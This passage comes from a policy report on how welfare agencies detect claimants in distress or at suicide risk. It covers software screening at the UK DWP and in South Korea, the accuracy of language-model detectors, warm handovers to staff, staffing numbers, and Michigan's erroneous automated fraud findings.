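4. Staff review the list and pass cases to the relevant benefit team or to specialists.
5. Letters that match none of the themes go to another program, which sorts them by subject, such as a change of address.

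BART is a general-purpose model that can classify text under a label without being trained on examples of that label. This let DWP build the scanner without a large collection of real letters from people in crisis. DWP tested the scanner on at least 15 invented documents for each theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed.

The test was too small to show much about the model's reliability, although DWP says the model handled the test data "without failure". A scanner that missed 18% of the letters on a theme would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 15 out of 15 right. Invented letters are also likely to be clearer than real ones, which may mention a suicidal thought in the middle of three pages about rent.

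After the launch, staff checked the scanner's results every day and adjusted the thresholds. DWP says precision improved, but it has published no error rates. Checking flagged letters reveals false alarms. To find letters the scanner missed, someone has to read a sample of the unflagged ones, and DWP does not mention doing this.

Staff escalated 126 cases from letters between 6 December 2023 and the end of March 2024. If the scanner was already reading 25,000 documents each working day, that is about one case per 16,000 documents. Without the scanner, some of those people might have waited much longer for help. But the number of escalations does not show how many people it missed. In 2024 Mel Stride, then the work and pensions secretary, said that the technology "massively outperforms human beings", according to Big Issue. The scanner does process post faster, but the published figures do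 not show that it is better at recognising distress.

The scanner works only on letters in English. DWP says the program's removal of personal details also covers "protected characteristics", which in British law include disability and pregnancy. If the program removes every mention of them, it deletes part of the reason some people need help and makes it harder to check whether the scanner works equally well for disabled people.

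Ordinary casework continues alongside the scanner, so a letter it misses still reaches a caseworker in time. But staff who trust the scanner may read unflagged letters less carefully.

### South Korea's search for households in crisis

Since December 2015 the South Korean government has searched public and private records for signs of poor households that never apply for benefits. The deaths of a mother and her two daughters in the Songpa district of Seoul in 2014 had drawn attention to such households. *The Current Status and Implications of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Kim, 2025) describes the system, which gathers 47 types of data, including electricity and water disconnections, unpaid health insurance premiums and high medical bills. In one round of searches in 2024, machine-learning models analysed records on about 9.5 million people and identified about 150,000 as being at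 high risk.

Local welfare staff receive the names, then call or visit the people and help them apply for support. They record the result, which the system's developers use to improve the models. Officials do not need to suspect anyone of wrongdoing, and someone matched wrongly usually just gets an unexpected call.

The system identified about 115,000 people in 2015, and 16% of them received support. In 2025 it identified 1.37 million people, and 880,000 of them (63.9%) received support, according to *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold* (Park, 2026).

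"Support" covers a wide range of help. In 2025 about 298,000 people received public services and 579,000 received private ones, such as food bank help or a charity donation. By Kim's figures, fewer than 2% of the people identified in 2023 received basic livelihood benefits, the main payment for people in poverty. Many households the system finds have too much income or property to qualify under strict rules, and what they get instead depends on where they live. The share who received support in 2025 was highest in the city of Sejong, at 94.8%.

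The support rate is a poor measure of the models' precision, because a person may be in serious trouble and get nothing, or get a food parcel without being in crisis. The rate also does not measure sensitivity, because it leaves out everyone the system failed to find.

An app that lets people report their own crisis or a neighbour's has identified people whom the data matching missed. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 170 of the 189 people in the crisis reports (89%) had never come up in the matching, according to Asia Business Daily's *If You Are Near an Isolated Youth*. This figure is not an estimate of the share of all households in crisis that the system misses, because people whom officials had already contacted had less reason to use the app.

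Addresses are a persistent weakness. After another mother and two daughters died in the city of Suwon in 2022, the government began to use phone numbers and actual places of residence to trace people who did not live at their registered address. It has repeatedly added data after publicised deaths, expanding the system from 16 types of data to 47. Kim notes that high-risk households still go undetected. In 2026 the health ministry planned home visits for about 3,000 people with unresolved cases, including some whom officials could not locate. It kept looking for people who had not responded instead of closing their cases.

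### Automated welfare calls

Officials could not easily ring everyone on these lists, so South Korea introduced an automated call for the first consultation. In the version described in Asia Business Daily's *"Resident, I am AI"... Gangbuk-gu Launches Pilot Operation of AI Welfare Bot*, the person first gets a text message with a local official's contact details. The software then rings to find out whether they need help and sends the results to the official, who later contacts people who were hard to reach.

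The text message matters because fewer people answer automated calls than ordinary ones. Those who do answer may not want to tell a machine about their health, debts or lost job. Bizhankook's *AI Welfare and Care Innovation Task Force Launches* reports that users often give poor ratings to similar services run by companies. It also quotes Nam Chan-seop, a professor of social welfare, who argues that isolated people need human contact as well as payments.

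These reports give no figure for how often the calls fail to detect a crisis. If someone tells the software that everything is fine, an official may never call them. In June 2026, the Gwanak district of Seoul began testing a safeguard for consultations by its staff. A team leader reviews the results of each first consultation for warning signs that a colleague missed, according to Herald Business. The same check would make sense for automated calls.

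### How well language models recognise suicidal statements

Language models can pick up meanings that a keyword list would miss. Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, found that small models handled explicit statements but failed on metaphor, sarcasm and subtle emotional cues. Their system uses a small model for clear cases and sends doubtful ones either to larger models, which vote, or to another program that uses psychological features. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.0% on mostly explicit posts and 99.7% on indirect ones.

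Those scores come from collections of posts made for research. A benefits agency's detector has to find a few worrying messages among thousands about bank details and missed appointments. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), commercial moderation tools, which websites use to screen posts, scored 0.86 out of 1 on posts from online crisis forums. On single sentences written by clinicians, including some with no reference to suicide, one tool's F1 score for high risk was between 0.40 and 0.43. The two tests differ in several ways, so the gap only suggests how much the choice of test can matter. The higher figure can't be taken as a detection rate, because every post in that test came from a crisis forum.

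*Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026) found that most research in this field does not report sensitivity and specificity at clinically useful thresholds. Without those figures, an agency cannot work out how many people a detector would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

The choice of model affects the workload too. In *aipsy-judge*, three models checked the same 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. The models disagreed on just 6.8% of the items, but Claude raised about 50% more flags than GPT-5. Compared with a psychologist, the models over-flagged more often than they under-flagged.

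### Other languages and dialects

Ma and colleagues studied calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline, which resemble calls to an agency more than social media posts do. Software at the helpline transcribed the Levantine Arabic calls and removed names. The researchers then compared the models' answers with the risk assessments that trained operators had made during the calls. The test for high risk used 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk.

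| Model and text | High-risk calls found, out of 18 | False alarms, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic-focused model, before training on the calls | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic-focused model, after training | 12 | 3 |
| General model on English translation, before training | 11 | 6 |
| General model on English translation, after training | 16 | 6 |

Training on local calls made a large difference. Translating the calls into English did not appear to hurt, perhaps because models have learned from much more English text. But the test was so small that one call changes sensitivity by more than five percentage points, and the uncertainty ranges of the two trained models overlap. The study used older models that anyone can download, so newer ones may do better without training on local calls.

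The best models distinguished calls in which the person spoke of a plan or an intention more easily than calls with milder suicidal thoughts, which sounded much like general distress. The researchers did not measure transcription errors, although crying, dialect and overlapping voices make such calls hard to transcribe. A detector that works on transcripts cannot recover mistranscribed words.

The result for Arabic may not hold for other languages. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) tested translation of crisis-related text out of English and found that quality varied widely and collapsed for Ganda and Tigrinya, two East African languages. The study did not concern suicide, and an agency would usually translate into English, but agencies should still test each language before relying on translated messages.

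Indirect wording also varies from place to place and changes over time. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) collected 10,003 messages with expressions used in Singapore, including abbreviations and young people's slang for suicide and self-harm. Six clinicians and peer supporters labelled the same 30 messages and recommended responses, but the labels chosen by two people in the same group overlapped by only about half on average. A detector's score therefore depends partly on whose labels it is tested against.

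Tan and colleagues also tested how five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, responded to 2,001 of the messages. The models gave support in 90.5% to 99.9% of the cases that called for it, but asked a clarifying question in only 60.0% to 82.5% of the cases that called for one. These figures are approximate because other AI models scored the responses, using standards based on the six practitioners' labels. The figures do not measure how well the models detect distress, but they suggest that a bot may comfort someone without finding out whether that person is in danger.

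### Testing a detector on the agency's own contacts

An agency cannot learn from a vendor's test how a detector will perform on the agency's own calls and letters. It can first run the software in the background while staff handle contacts as usual, then compare the software's flags with the judgement of trained reviewers. At least two people should review the difficult cases independently, since they will often disagree.

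Missed cases are the hardest to count. In the invented example, 50 people at acute risk are among 96,565 unflagged contacts. A random sample of 1,000 of these contacts would contain about half a case on average, and most samples would contain none. A manager could easily take a sample with no cases as proof that the detector misses nobody.

Taking extra samples where misses are likely is more efficient. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged contacts and 1,000 of the other 91,565. Each missed case they find in the first group then represents five, and each one in the second represents about 92. *Beyond the Flag* proposes a similar method for research data, in which the sample includes ordinary text and researchers record how likely each item was to be chosen so that they can adjust the results to real conditions. Staff can also check whether the detector flagged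 earlier messages from people whose cases later turned out to have been serious.

The number of real cases in the test limits how precisely an agency can measure the detector's sensitivity. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about three percentage points, it needs nearly 400 people at acute risk in a simple random test. It also needs enough cases in each main language and channel to see whether the detector fails in some of them, such as Arabic or handwritten letters. A small agency may have to combine several months of data or share a test with others.

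The agency should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the transcription software or the threshold. It should also repeat the test when the benefit rules change, since a new kind of debt letter, for example, will lead people to write about new problems.

### Surveillance and the fear of being flagged

Many people would want an agency to notice if they were in danger, but may not want it to search their messages and bills for signs. In South Korea, people sometimes ask the official at their door how the government knew they were in trouble. Kim warns that such encounters can reduce trust in public services. The Independent mentions a report that DWP does not tell British claimants that software screens their letters, which has concerned welfare experts.

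Screening a letter that someone sent to the agency is less intrusive than collecting records of their unpaid bills. The sender expects the agency to read the letter and may hope for a response to its contents. But they may not expect the agency to keep a label such as "suicide" and use it for something else.

Claimants have reason to worry about other uses, because the department that offers help also looks for fraud. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, says that a flag from DWP's fraud tools can lead to payment delays or intrusive demands for documents. DWP says its letter scanner does not affect anyone's benefit. Claimants have little way to check this, and the charity Turn2us told Big Issue that many people already distrust the department's use of AI.

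Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised DWP for withholding its fairness analysis of a fraud model. DWP said that publishing the analysis could help fraudsters, but that reason is much weaker for a distress detector. It would help if DWP published the scanner's error rates by language and type of need, which it could do without listing the words that trigger a flag.

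Parents may also fear that admitting they cannot cope will lead to a visit from child protection officers. An agency cannot promise complete confidentiality, since a child or adult may be in danger. DWP describes one person whose family withheld food and locked them in a flat. Staff made a safeguarding referral, and the person got emergency housing and a social worker. But a parent who is only short of money needs to know that asking for food will not by itself lead to a referral. The agency should explain plainly when it contacts social services and, where safe, tell the person first.

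### Asking, consent and separate data

An agency can avoid some of the guesswork by asking every claimant whether anything makes it hard to use the phone, open letters or fill in forms, and what would help. PublicTechnology's *DWP targets use of digital in identifying and supporting customer needs* (2025) describes both a survey that identifies barriers to communication and a place in Universal Credit for staff to record support needs. DWP also hopes to let people enter their own needs once, in a system that all its services can use, so that they don't have to repeat a painful story to each new official.

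Systems should first ask people whether they need help, and use detection as a backup, because some people will not answer if they are ashamed, afraid or unaware that they need help. Detection matters most for acute risk, which may begin months after someone filled in a form saying that all was well.

An agency can ask permission before it adds a vulnerability indicator to a person's file or shares the reason with another service, but it cannot sensibly ask before reading a message that may contain a suicide threat. People are also less free to refuse an agency that pays their rent, so refusing must not affect their benefit. Even where the agency does not need consent, it should tell people that software screens their messages, what it looks for and who sees the result.

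The most important protection is to keep support data out of fraud detection. A late-night message or a missed appointment may be a sign of distress, but if it also raises someone's fraud score, people will learn to hide such signs. The agency should ban this use in its rules and design its systems so that fraud staff cannot search distress flags or use them to train a model.

Complete separation would prevent vulnerability indicators from changing how compliance staff treat people, as Robodebt's were supposed to do. The solution is to give those staff the instruction without the reason. A fraud officer might see "ring before sending a letter" or "do not stop payment without a specialist's approval", while the claimant's diagnosis and messages stay with the support team.

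## Handing a distressed person to a member of staff

When software or an employee notices that someone is in distress, the agency has to escalate the case, which means moving it from software or ordinary staff to a person with more skill or authority. Specialists usually recommend a warm handover, in which the first handler stays until the next person has answered and knows the case. A handler who connects the call and leaves can't tell whether anyone picked it up.

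### The handover, step by step

Suppose that the agency has begun to take repayments from Rosa's benefit, and late one afternoon she types into its chatbot that she can't go on like this. A good handover would go as follows:

1. The bot treats the message as a possible sign of acute risk and stops asking about her debt. It does not need to be certain.
2. It tells her that a member of staff is taking over, and what that person can do for her.
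3. It keeps the chat open and asks for her phone number in case the connection fails.
4. It sends the employee a short summary with her exact words, her reason for getting in touch, her number, her language and, if she has given it, her location.
5. It stays in the chat until the employee has read the summary and written to her. If nobody has answered within, say, a minute, it alerts a team leader and tells Rosa what is happening.
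6. The employee helps her and records what they agreed, including what the agency will do and by when.
7. The employee rings her back at once if the connection drops, and otherwise at the agreed time, even if the conversation went well.

Services Australia's *Customers talking about suicide or self-harm* includes a script in which the employee tells the caller that a social worker will join the call. The employee also promises to ring back if the line drops, and warns that someone may come to check on the caller if nobody can reach them. This warning makes a visit less likely to shock the caller.

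The summary spares people from telling a painful story twice, but the employee also needs access to the case. In New York State, a food programme for mothers and young children added live chat with staff to its chatbot, but the state's chat staff could not open the systems that held applicants' cases, so they often had to refer people to local agencies. According to Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*, the state decided to improve the chatbot instead of investing in live chat. That may be sensible for eligibility questions, but a person in crisis needs to reach staff who can open their case.

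### What the bot must not do

A bot must not argue with someone in distress, ask for proof, end the chat or only recite a crisis number. Software that can read the agency's records can easily make the mistake of arguing. If Rosa writes that the debt is false and that she can't cope, a bot may reply that the debt is correct. A British public body's *FOI248 Response Document 8 Desk Aide* lists arguing, problem solving and giving advice among the things staff should avoid on such calls. Services Australia forbids its child support staff from asking a person to take back a statement about suicide.

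Identity checks and medical evidence can wait until after the transfer, and a failed security question should not stop it. The employee may still need to confirm who the person is before discussing the file. Many chat programs close a conversation after a few minutes of silence, and designers should make them keep it open once someone has mentioned harm.

The bot should still show a crisis number in case the transfer fails. But Services Australia tells staff that referring someone to a national helpline is "not a substitute" for an assessment by its own social worker. It also gives staff direct questions to ask about suicidal thoughts and tells them that asking does not encourage suicide. A trained employee can follow up on the answer. Language models often fail to do this, so a bot should start the transfer without waiting for an answer.

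### Three agencies' instructions

Britain's DWP publishes its six-point plan for Universal Credit staff in *Suicide or self-harm*. SSA's *Field Offices (FOs) Handling Potential Suicidal or Homicidal Threats* (2023) sets out the American rules for local benefit offices. The table compares both with the Australian instructions.

| | DWP | Services Australia | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who helps the person | The employee who took the call, while a colleague listens | A social worker, through a priority line | The employee, who alerts a manager |
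| No immediate danger | Details of a health helpline, a doctor or local organisations | The social worker assesses the risk and arranges support | The employee uses judgement and refers the person to community agencies |
| Immediate danger | Any employee can call 999 | An authorised employee calls Triple Zero | The employee alerts management and a community service or the police |
| Afterwards | A record, within a day if possible, and a manager's review | An incident record and an update to the person's file | A record on the claim file and possibly a "high risk" alert |

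DWP's plan avoids the risk of losing the caller in a transfer. The employee asks where the claimant is, who is with them and whether they are having treatment, while a colleague, called a support partner, takes notes, looks up phone numbers and helps to call emergency services. Staff must practise the plan through role-play at least twice a year, but they are not clinicians. The plan also does not require a follow-up call, so DWP may never learn whether a caller given a list of phone numbers rang any of them.

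The plan is also weak when the warning comes from a relative, friend or landlord. DWP generally expects that person to manage the situation, and if they can, its staff tell them the department will take no further action. A relative may be able to get the claimant to a doctor but can't stop the deductions from the claimant's benefit.

In Australia, a professional judges the risk if one is available. If the caller hangs up or refuses help, the employee still consults a social worker, who may try to ring back. If no social worker is free, or it is after 5pm where the caller lives, the employee asks for the caller's consent to a transfer to the police or an ambulance. Someone who rings after 5pm may therefore be offered a transfer to the police instead of counselling.

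The US Social Security Administration uses the same instructions for threats of suicide and murder. Managers can put a suicidal visitor on the same alert system as someone who has threatened staff, which could discourage people from speaking openly. The agency also has some good rules. Staff should explain fully how to appeal and consider making named colleagues responsible for later contact. They may also postpone a review of the person's disability benefit, which immediately removes one source of pressure.

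All three agencies tell staff to act immediately in an emergency, but none sets a limit in minutes. A bot adds a transfer if it sends the caller to general staff, who then have to find a specialist. If 5% of callers were lost at each transfer, about 14% would be lost after three. When someone mentions suicide, the bot should transfer them directly to the team that will handle the case.

Written messages need the same urgency as spoken ones. Services Australia's child support staff must phone the writer immediately. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions requires staff to make "every effort" to reach the claimant and suggests a home visit if they can't do so by phone, but sets no deadline.

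### Calling emergency services without consent

DWP staff can call 999 without a claimant's consent, but they should tell the claimant what they are doing and why, because the unexpected arrival of police or paramedics may cause more distress. In Australia, only authorised staff, such as team leaders and the more senior social workers, may pass on a person's details without consent. Other employees must alert one of them at once if someone is in immediate danger.

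American law allows the Social Security Administration (SSA) to disclose a person's information without consent in a life-or-death emergency when it believes that harm is imminent. Under SSA's *Disclosures Without Consent in Health and Safety Situations* (2020), staff can contact a mental health clinic or hotline as well as the police. They must notify the person afterwards, but the law sets no deadline.

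The *Debt Management Vulnerability Toolkit for frontline debt management staff V2* (Government Debt Management Function, 2025), a British guide for staff who collect public debts, has the clearest guidance on when to call the emergency services. Staff should call if someone is harming themselves, has just done so or is about to, is unable to respond, or clearly intends to take their own life or has a plan to do so.

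Confidential helplines can also call emergency services against a caller's wishes. The Nightline Association, a student listening service, consulted helplines including Samaritans for *Suicide calls*, and all of them would do this in certain circumstances.

DWP's rule is faster, and Australia's gives a second person the chance to prevent a needless police visit. An agency could combine them by letting any employee call the emergency services when harm is under way and requiring a quick second opinion in less certain cases. The emergency services sometimes decline to visit. When they do, Services Australia tells staff to record the reason and consult a team leader if they are still worried.

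### What debt advisers do differently

Charities and debt collectors in Britain use a protocol called BLAKE, which stands for breathe, listen, ask, keep safe and end. It appears in both Money and Mental Health's *Vulnerability resource pack* (2018) and the government toolkit. The employee takes a moment to focus and acknowledges what the person has said, listens for signs of immediate danger, and asks about anything that is still unclear. Keeping the person safe may mean calling for help and staying on the line until it comes. The employee also reassures them that the money can be dealt with later. If the call can be ended, the employee first sums up what the two of them have agreed.

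Staff can use BLAKE before a specialist arrives, and they can refer the person at any point. Fitch (2017) argues in *Customers who are thinking about suicide* that front-line staff need these skills even where a specialist team exists. People often disclose suicidal thoughts because they trust the person they are speaking to, and that trust "isn't as easily transferred as a call". The specialist may also be busy, or the customer may not want one.

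Someone who confided in a chatbot because it was not a person may be alarmed when an employee takes over. The chatbot can reduce this alarm by explaining the handover before it happens and letting the conversation continue in writing, since the person may have been avoiding a phone call.

Fitch also wants organisations to contact the person again in the days and weeks after a disclosure, partly to sort out the debt. Services Australia says social workers can follow a safety assessment with casework that generally lasts six to eight weeks.

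### Warm handover, callback or crisis line

A warm handover is best when a person is at acute risk, because someone stays with them throughout. However, it occupies two handlers for part of the call and requires an employee to be free at the right moment.

Callbacks are better suited to people who are distressed but not at acute risk. Someone who is confused by a letter but can't talk at work would get more help from a call scheduled for six o'clock than from an hour on hold. For someone at acute risk, waiting for a callback is dangerous, especially if the wait is nearly two hours, as it was on average for ordinary callbacks from the Social Security Administration.

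Outside organisations offer skills that a benefits agency lacks. StepChange, a British debt charity, accepts both warm transfers and online referrals, and people who dislike the phone can use its online service at their own pace. Crisis lines have trained listeners, often available at night. But a crisis line cannot open Rosa's file or stop the deductions, and she may hang up before she reaches it.

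A specialist quoted in Government Executive's *‘Suicide is only one option'* (2026) recommended a "warm handoff" from the Social Security Administration (SSA) to a crisis line. SSA says it trains employees to encourage callers to stay on the line while it connects them to the suicide prevention hotline. At night, an agency could transfer the person this way and have its own staff call them the next morning about the benefit problem.

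These recommendations rest on professional judgement. The agencies' protocols contain no figures on how many transfers fail or how many people give up while waiting for a specialist.

### Handovers that fail after the call

A referral can fail even when the call went well. In a DWP staff survey that ministers described in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Safeguarding and culture at DWP* (2026), 87% of respondents felt confident about identifying safeguarding concerns, meaning signs of harm, abuse or neglect. Only 70% said they understood how to escalate such a concern, and 57% said they understood how to document it. Respondents rated themselves, so these figures may be too high.

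Poor records have affected DWP's referrals to safeguarding adults boards, which bring together councils, the police and health services. Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, told the committee that boards had been rejecting referrals for lacking the necessary information. He could not say how common this was because DWP's front-line operations did not yet count their referrals.

Help can also stop too early. When DWP moved people from an older sickness benefit to Universal Credit, staff supported vulnerable claimants until they made a claim. Some then failed the identity checks or missed another step and received no money. Couling said DWP had responded by investigating unfinished claims before closing them.

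Rushanara Ali, a member of the committee, described a constituent who became suicidal during a Universal Credit application and went into hospital. Ali had written to the department three times in August without a substantive reply. The minister, Stephen Timms, apologised. An MP's letter is a form of escalation, and somebody has to check how urgent it is when it arrives.

### Advanced support teams and home visits

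When the six-point plan has not resolved a case, DWP refers it to its Advanced Customer Support teams. A central team first sorts the referrals and checks that staff have tried the ordinary procedures. According to DWP, the Advanced Customer Support teams had 37 senior leaders across Great Britain in April 2025. These leaders coach other staff and bring in councils, health services and charities when a case needs more than one organisation.

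A bot that answers a caller's question correctly and then ends the call can miss that the caller is in danger. One elderly customer rang to ask when the next payment was due, but also had no money left, was being threatened by a local gang and spoke of suicidal feelings. Staff made sure the customer was safe, and a senior leader then discovered that criminals had taken over the home. The leader made sure the benefit payments were secure and worked with the council to secure the property.

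In another case, the department owed a large sum to a customer at risk of homelessness and domestic abuse. Paying it all at once could have exposed the customer to exploitation, so a senior leader, colleagues and social services arranged smaller payments over 18 months.

The teams supported 10,830 customers through referrals to senior leaders in 2023-24, or about 290 for each leader. Timms told the committee that they also received 6,500 referrals from outside organisations in 2025-26. But welfare rights advisers still have no direct line to the senior leaders and have complained of gatekeeping. Timms replied that the whole department should respond to advisers and that he did not think it was the senior leaders' role to be accessible to every welfare rights organisation. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme suggested a national phone line for advocates.

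Visiting officers see people who cannot use DWP's services in any other way. They can help with a claim or explain a decision, and staff can now send them to explain an overpayment to someone who may be vulnerable or owes a large amount. DWP had more than 600 of them in April 2025, and visits supported 155,000 customers in 2023-24. Couling later doubled the visiting teams for the move to Universal Credit. DWP is also testing appointments in council offices and by video, because some people don't want an official in their home.

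As work and pensions secretary, McFadden (2025) told Parliament that a review had found DWP staff varied in awareness, skills and accountability. He promised stronger escalation routes and a published policy by the end of the first year of a five-year plan. By September 2026 about 12,000 staff had taken a basic safeguarding course, up from 300, though it remained voluntary for most of them.

### The strain on staff

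Staff who deal with debt often speak with people who may be suicidal. Money and Mental Health's *Vulnerability: the experience of debt advisers* (2018) found that 56% of advisers had spoken in the past year with a client they seriously believed might take their own life. Fitch reported the same of one in four front-line debt collectors. A quarter of the collectors were unsure what to do in such a situation, and 37% felt they had not had enough training.

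In early 2026, SSA rushed to fill its phone lines, moving employees who process claims, manage technology or work in finance onto the phones after three hours of training. A training video told them to remind suicidal callers that suicide was "only one option", according to Government Executive. Caitlin Thompson, a psychologist and former national director of suicide prevention at the US veterans' department, said nobody should say this to someone who might be suicidal. She advised asking whether the caller felt safe and, if not, working with a supervisor to reach a crisis line.

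The reassigned staff were supposed to take simple calls, but in the first week they got questions about prison and immigration status. A senior SSA official denied that these staff lacked training. Senator Warren's office (2026) said the agency had promised them eight hours of training, which experienced phone staff already considered too little. DWP, by comparison, gives all customer-facing staff two days of mental health training, which includes the six-point plan.

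Training does not stop the work from distressing staff. DWP tells staff that they are not responsible for what a claimant later does. It also offers them a 24-hour counselling line and includes the support partner in the manager's review. The government toolkit recommends talking to a colleague before taking the next call, particularly for people working from home. An agency that measures staff by calls per hour will have trouble giving them time for this.

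### How many staff the work needs

The invented agency with 100,000 contacts a month received 3,435 flags from its detector, most of them false alarms. An employee still has to respond to each one:

- At 20 minutes per flag, the work takes 3,435 × 20 ÷ 60 = 1,145 hours a month.
- After leave, training, breaks and record-keeping, each employee has about 100 hours a month for contact.
- The agency therefore needs 1,145 ÷ 100 = 11.45, or about 12 staff.

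Twelve staff are enough only if the flags arrive at an even pace. If the service is open for 168 hours a month, about seven of the 12 are on duty at a time, and nearly all of them are always busy. Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that assumes calls arrive at random, suggests that more than nine in ten flags would have to wait. If unanswered flags carried over from day to day, the average wait would eventually exceed an hour and a half. With ten people on duty, only about one in five flags would have to wait, and the average wait would be just over a minute.

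Keeping ten people on duty takes about 17 staff, who would spend roughly a third of their contact time waiting for the next flag. This spare capacity lets someone at acute risk get an answer in time, though a manager looking for savings may see it as five people too many.

Of the 3,435 flags each month, 450 are correct, and each of those conversations needs a second employee for support. Twenty minutes of support per conversation adds 150 hours a month, and a 15-minute debrief for both employees adds another 225, which together require nearly four more staff. Even shared among 17 people, the 450 cases come to about 26 each per month, or more than one every working day, so the agency should rotate staff through other work.

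Now suppose that the agency starts sending 20,000 debt letters a week, the same rate as Robodebt after its full launch. If one letter in ten prompts a 20-minute call, the arithmetic is:

- 20,000 × 10% = 2,000 calls a week.
- 2,000 × 20 ÷ 60 = 667 hours a week.
- At 25 contact hours a week each, the agency needs about 27 more staff.

One call for every ten letters may be far too low an estimate when the letters stop a payment. HMRC received nearly one call for each enquiry it opened in its Child Benefit exercise, although some people probably rang more than once. At that rate, answering the calls from 20,000 letters would take about 250 staff.

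Reassigning staff from elsewhere does not solve the problem. After SSA moved field office employees to its phone line in July 2025, workers told Government Executive that service had got worse. The agency lost more than 7,400 employees in 2025, including 1,387 who dealt with the public, according to *Senate Democrats push Social Security on employee reassignments to phone line* (2026), from Senator Warren's office.

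The agency should instead limit the letters it sends each week to the number its staff can support. An employee with 25 contact hours a week can take 75 calls of 20 minutes, which covers 750 letters if one in ten leads to a call. Ten trained employees can therefore support 7,500 letters a week. The agency should start with a small batch, count the calls and recalculate the limit. If one letter in five leads to a call, the limit falls to 3,750, and the rest of the letters should wait until more staff are trained.

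## Giving staff the power to pause and correct decisions

An employee who answers Rosa within a minute and listens well can help her through the evening. But if the employee cannot stop the deductions from her benefit, Rosa will be short of money again on the next payday. Many Dutch parents reached telephone staff who could neither see the reason for a decision nor change it.

A trained assessor who visits the person at home can also lack the power to change a decision. An Australian petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, describes a person with a brain tumour who needs physiotherapy to keep walking. After a reassessment, a computer program set the person's care funding at what the petitioner calls a fraction of the earlier support, and the assessor could not change it. The petition gives one side of one case, but government instructions confirm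 that assessors had to accept such results.

### Powers at first contact

Rosa's debt is based on a flight she never took. The first employee she speaks to needs five powers to correct the error, each with some protection against misuse.

| Power | What it does for Rosa | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Pause recovery | Stops the deductions while someone checks the debt | The agency sets a date to review the pause |
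| Restore a payment | Restarts her benefit if the agency has stopped it | A colleague approves large amounts |
| Accept other evidence | Lets payslips and a letter from her son's school replace travel papers | The employee records why the evidence is convincing |
| Correct the record | Marks the flight as not taken, so that the next data match does not raise the same debt | Auditors can still see the old entry |
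| Report a suspected fault | Tells the team that runs the match that it treats bookings as journeys | The team must reply by a deadline |

Any employee should be able to pause recovery alone, because a colleague can easily reverse a pause. The other powers need more care, since staff can be deceived or may favour a friend.

Managers can ignore a fault report if they have no deadline for responding, as they did with Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that managers have a process for reviewing and responding to staff feedback. A report about one case may reveal a fault that affects thousands of others, and someone more senior must then decide whether to pause the whole system.

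Staff also need software that lets them use their powers. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Targeted Compliance Framework* summarises an investigation into automated cancellations of Australian jobseekers' payments. The computer system had not been updated after the law changed, and the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

### Michigan's MiDAS

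Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud without any employee checking the accusations. The agency was under financial pressure and had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $50 million, to decide fraud cases. It also used the software to review claims from the previous six years, as far back as 2007.

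In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of the process. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, or gave answers the software treated as suspicious, MiDAS made a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take claimants' tax refunds and wages. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work.

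Michigan later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions about unemployment fraud, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) says that the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015. When the state first reviewed the findings that no person had examined, 93% were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

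The state auditor reached a similar figure by looking at appeals, which upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that figure alone would probably exaggerate the error rate. But the auditor also found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, and as a result many people with strong cases missed the deadline to appeal.

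Robert Charette reported the results of a fuller review in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS made alone, 85% were wrong. Employees took some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference. The 44% error rate also means that those employees were a weak check.

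The agency could have checked all 40,195 cases with about nine employees, assuming each check took half an hour and each employee had 100 hours a month for casework. The checks would have taken about 20,100 hours over 22 months.

Two sets of claimants won settlements. A federal case brought on behalf of the United Auto Workers union, a legal centre and several accused people ended in early 2017. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency had to review each fraud case the computer had generated and give people proper notice and time to respond.

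The second case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. The state argued that it did not have to pay compensation, but the Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022). The state then agreed to pay $20 million, which the attorney general called "fair compensation" (*Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024. Only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015 could claim. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, this was about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people the software had accused. The settlement averages about $2,500 for each eligible person before legal fees.

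### Australia's aged care assessments

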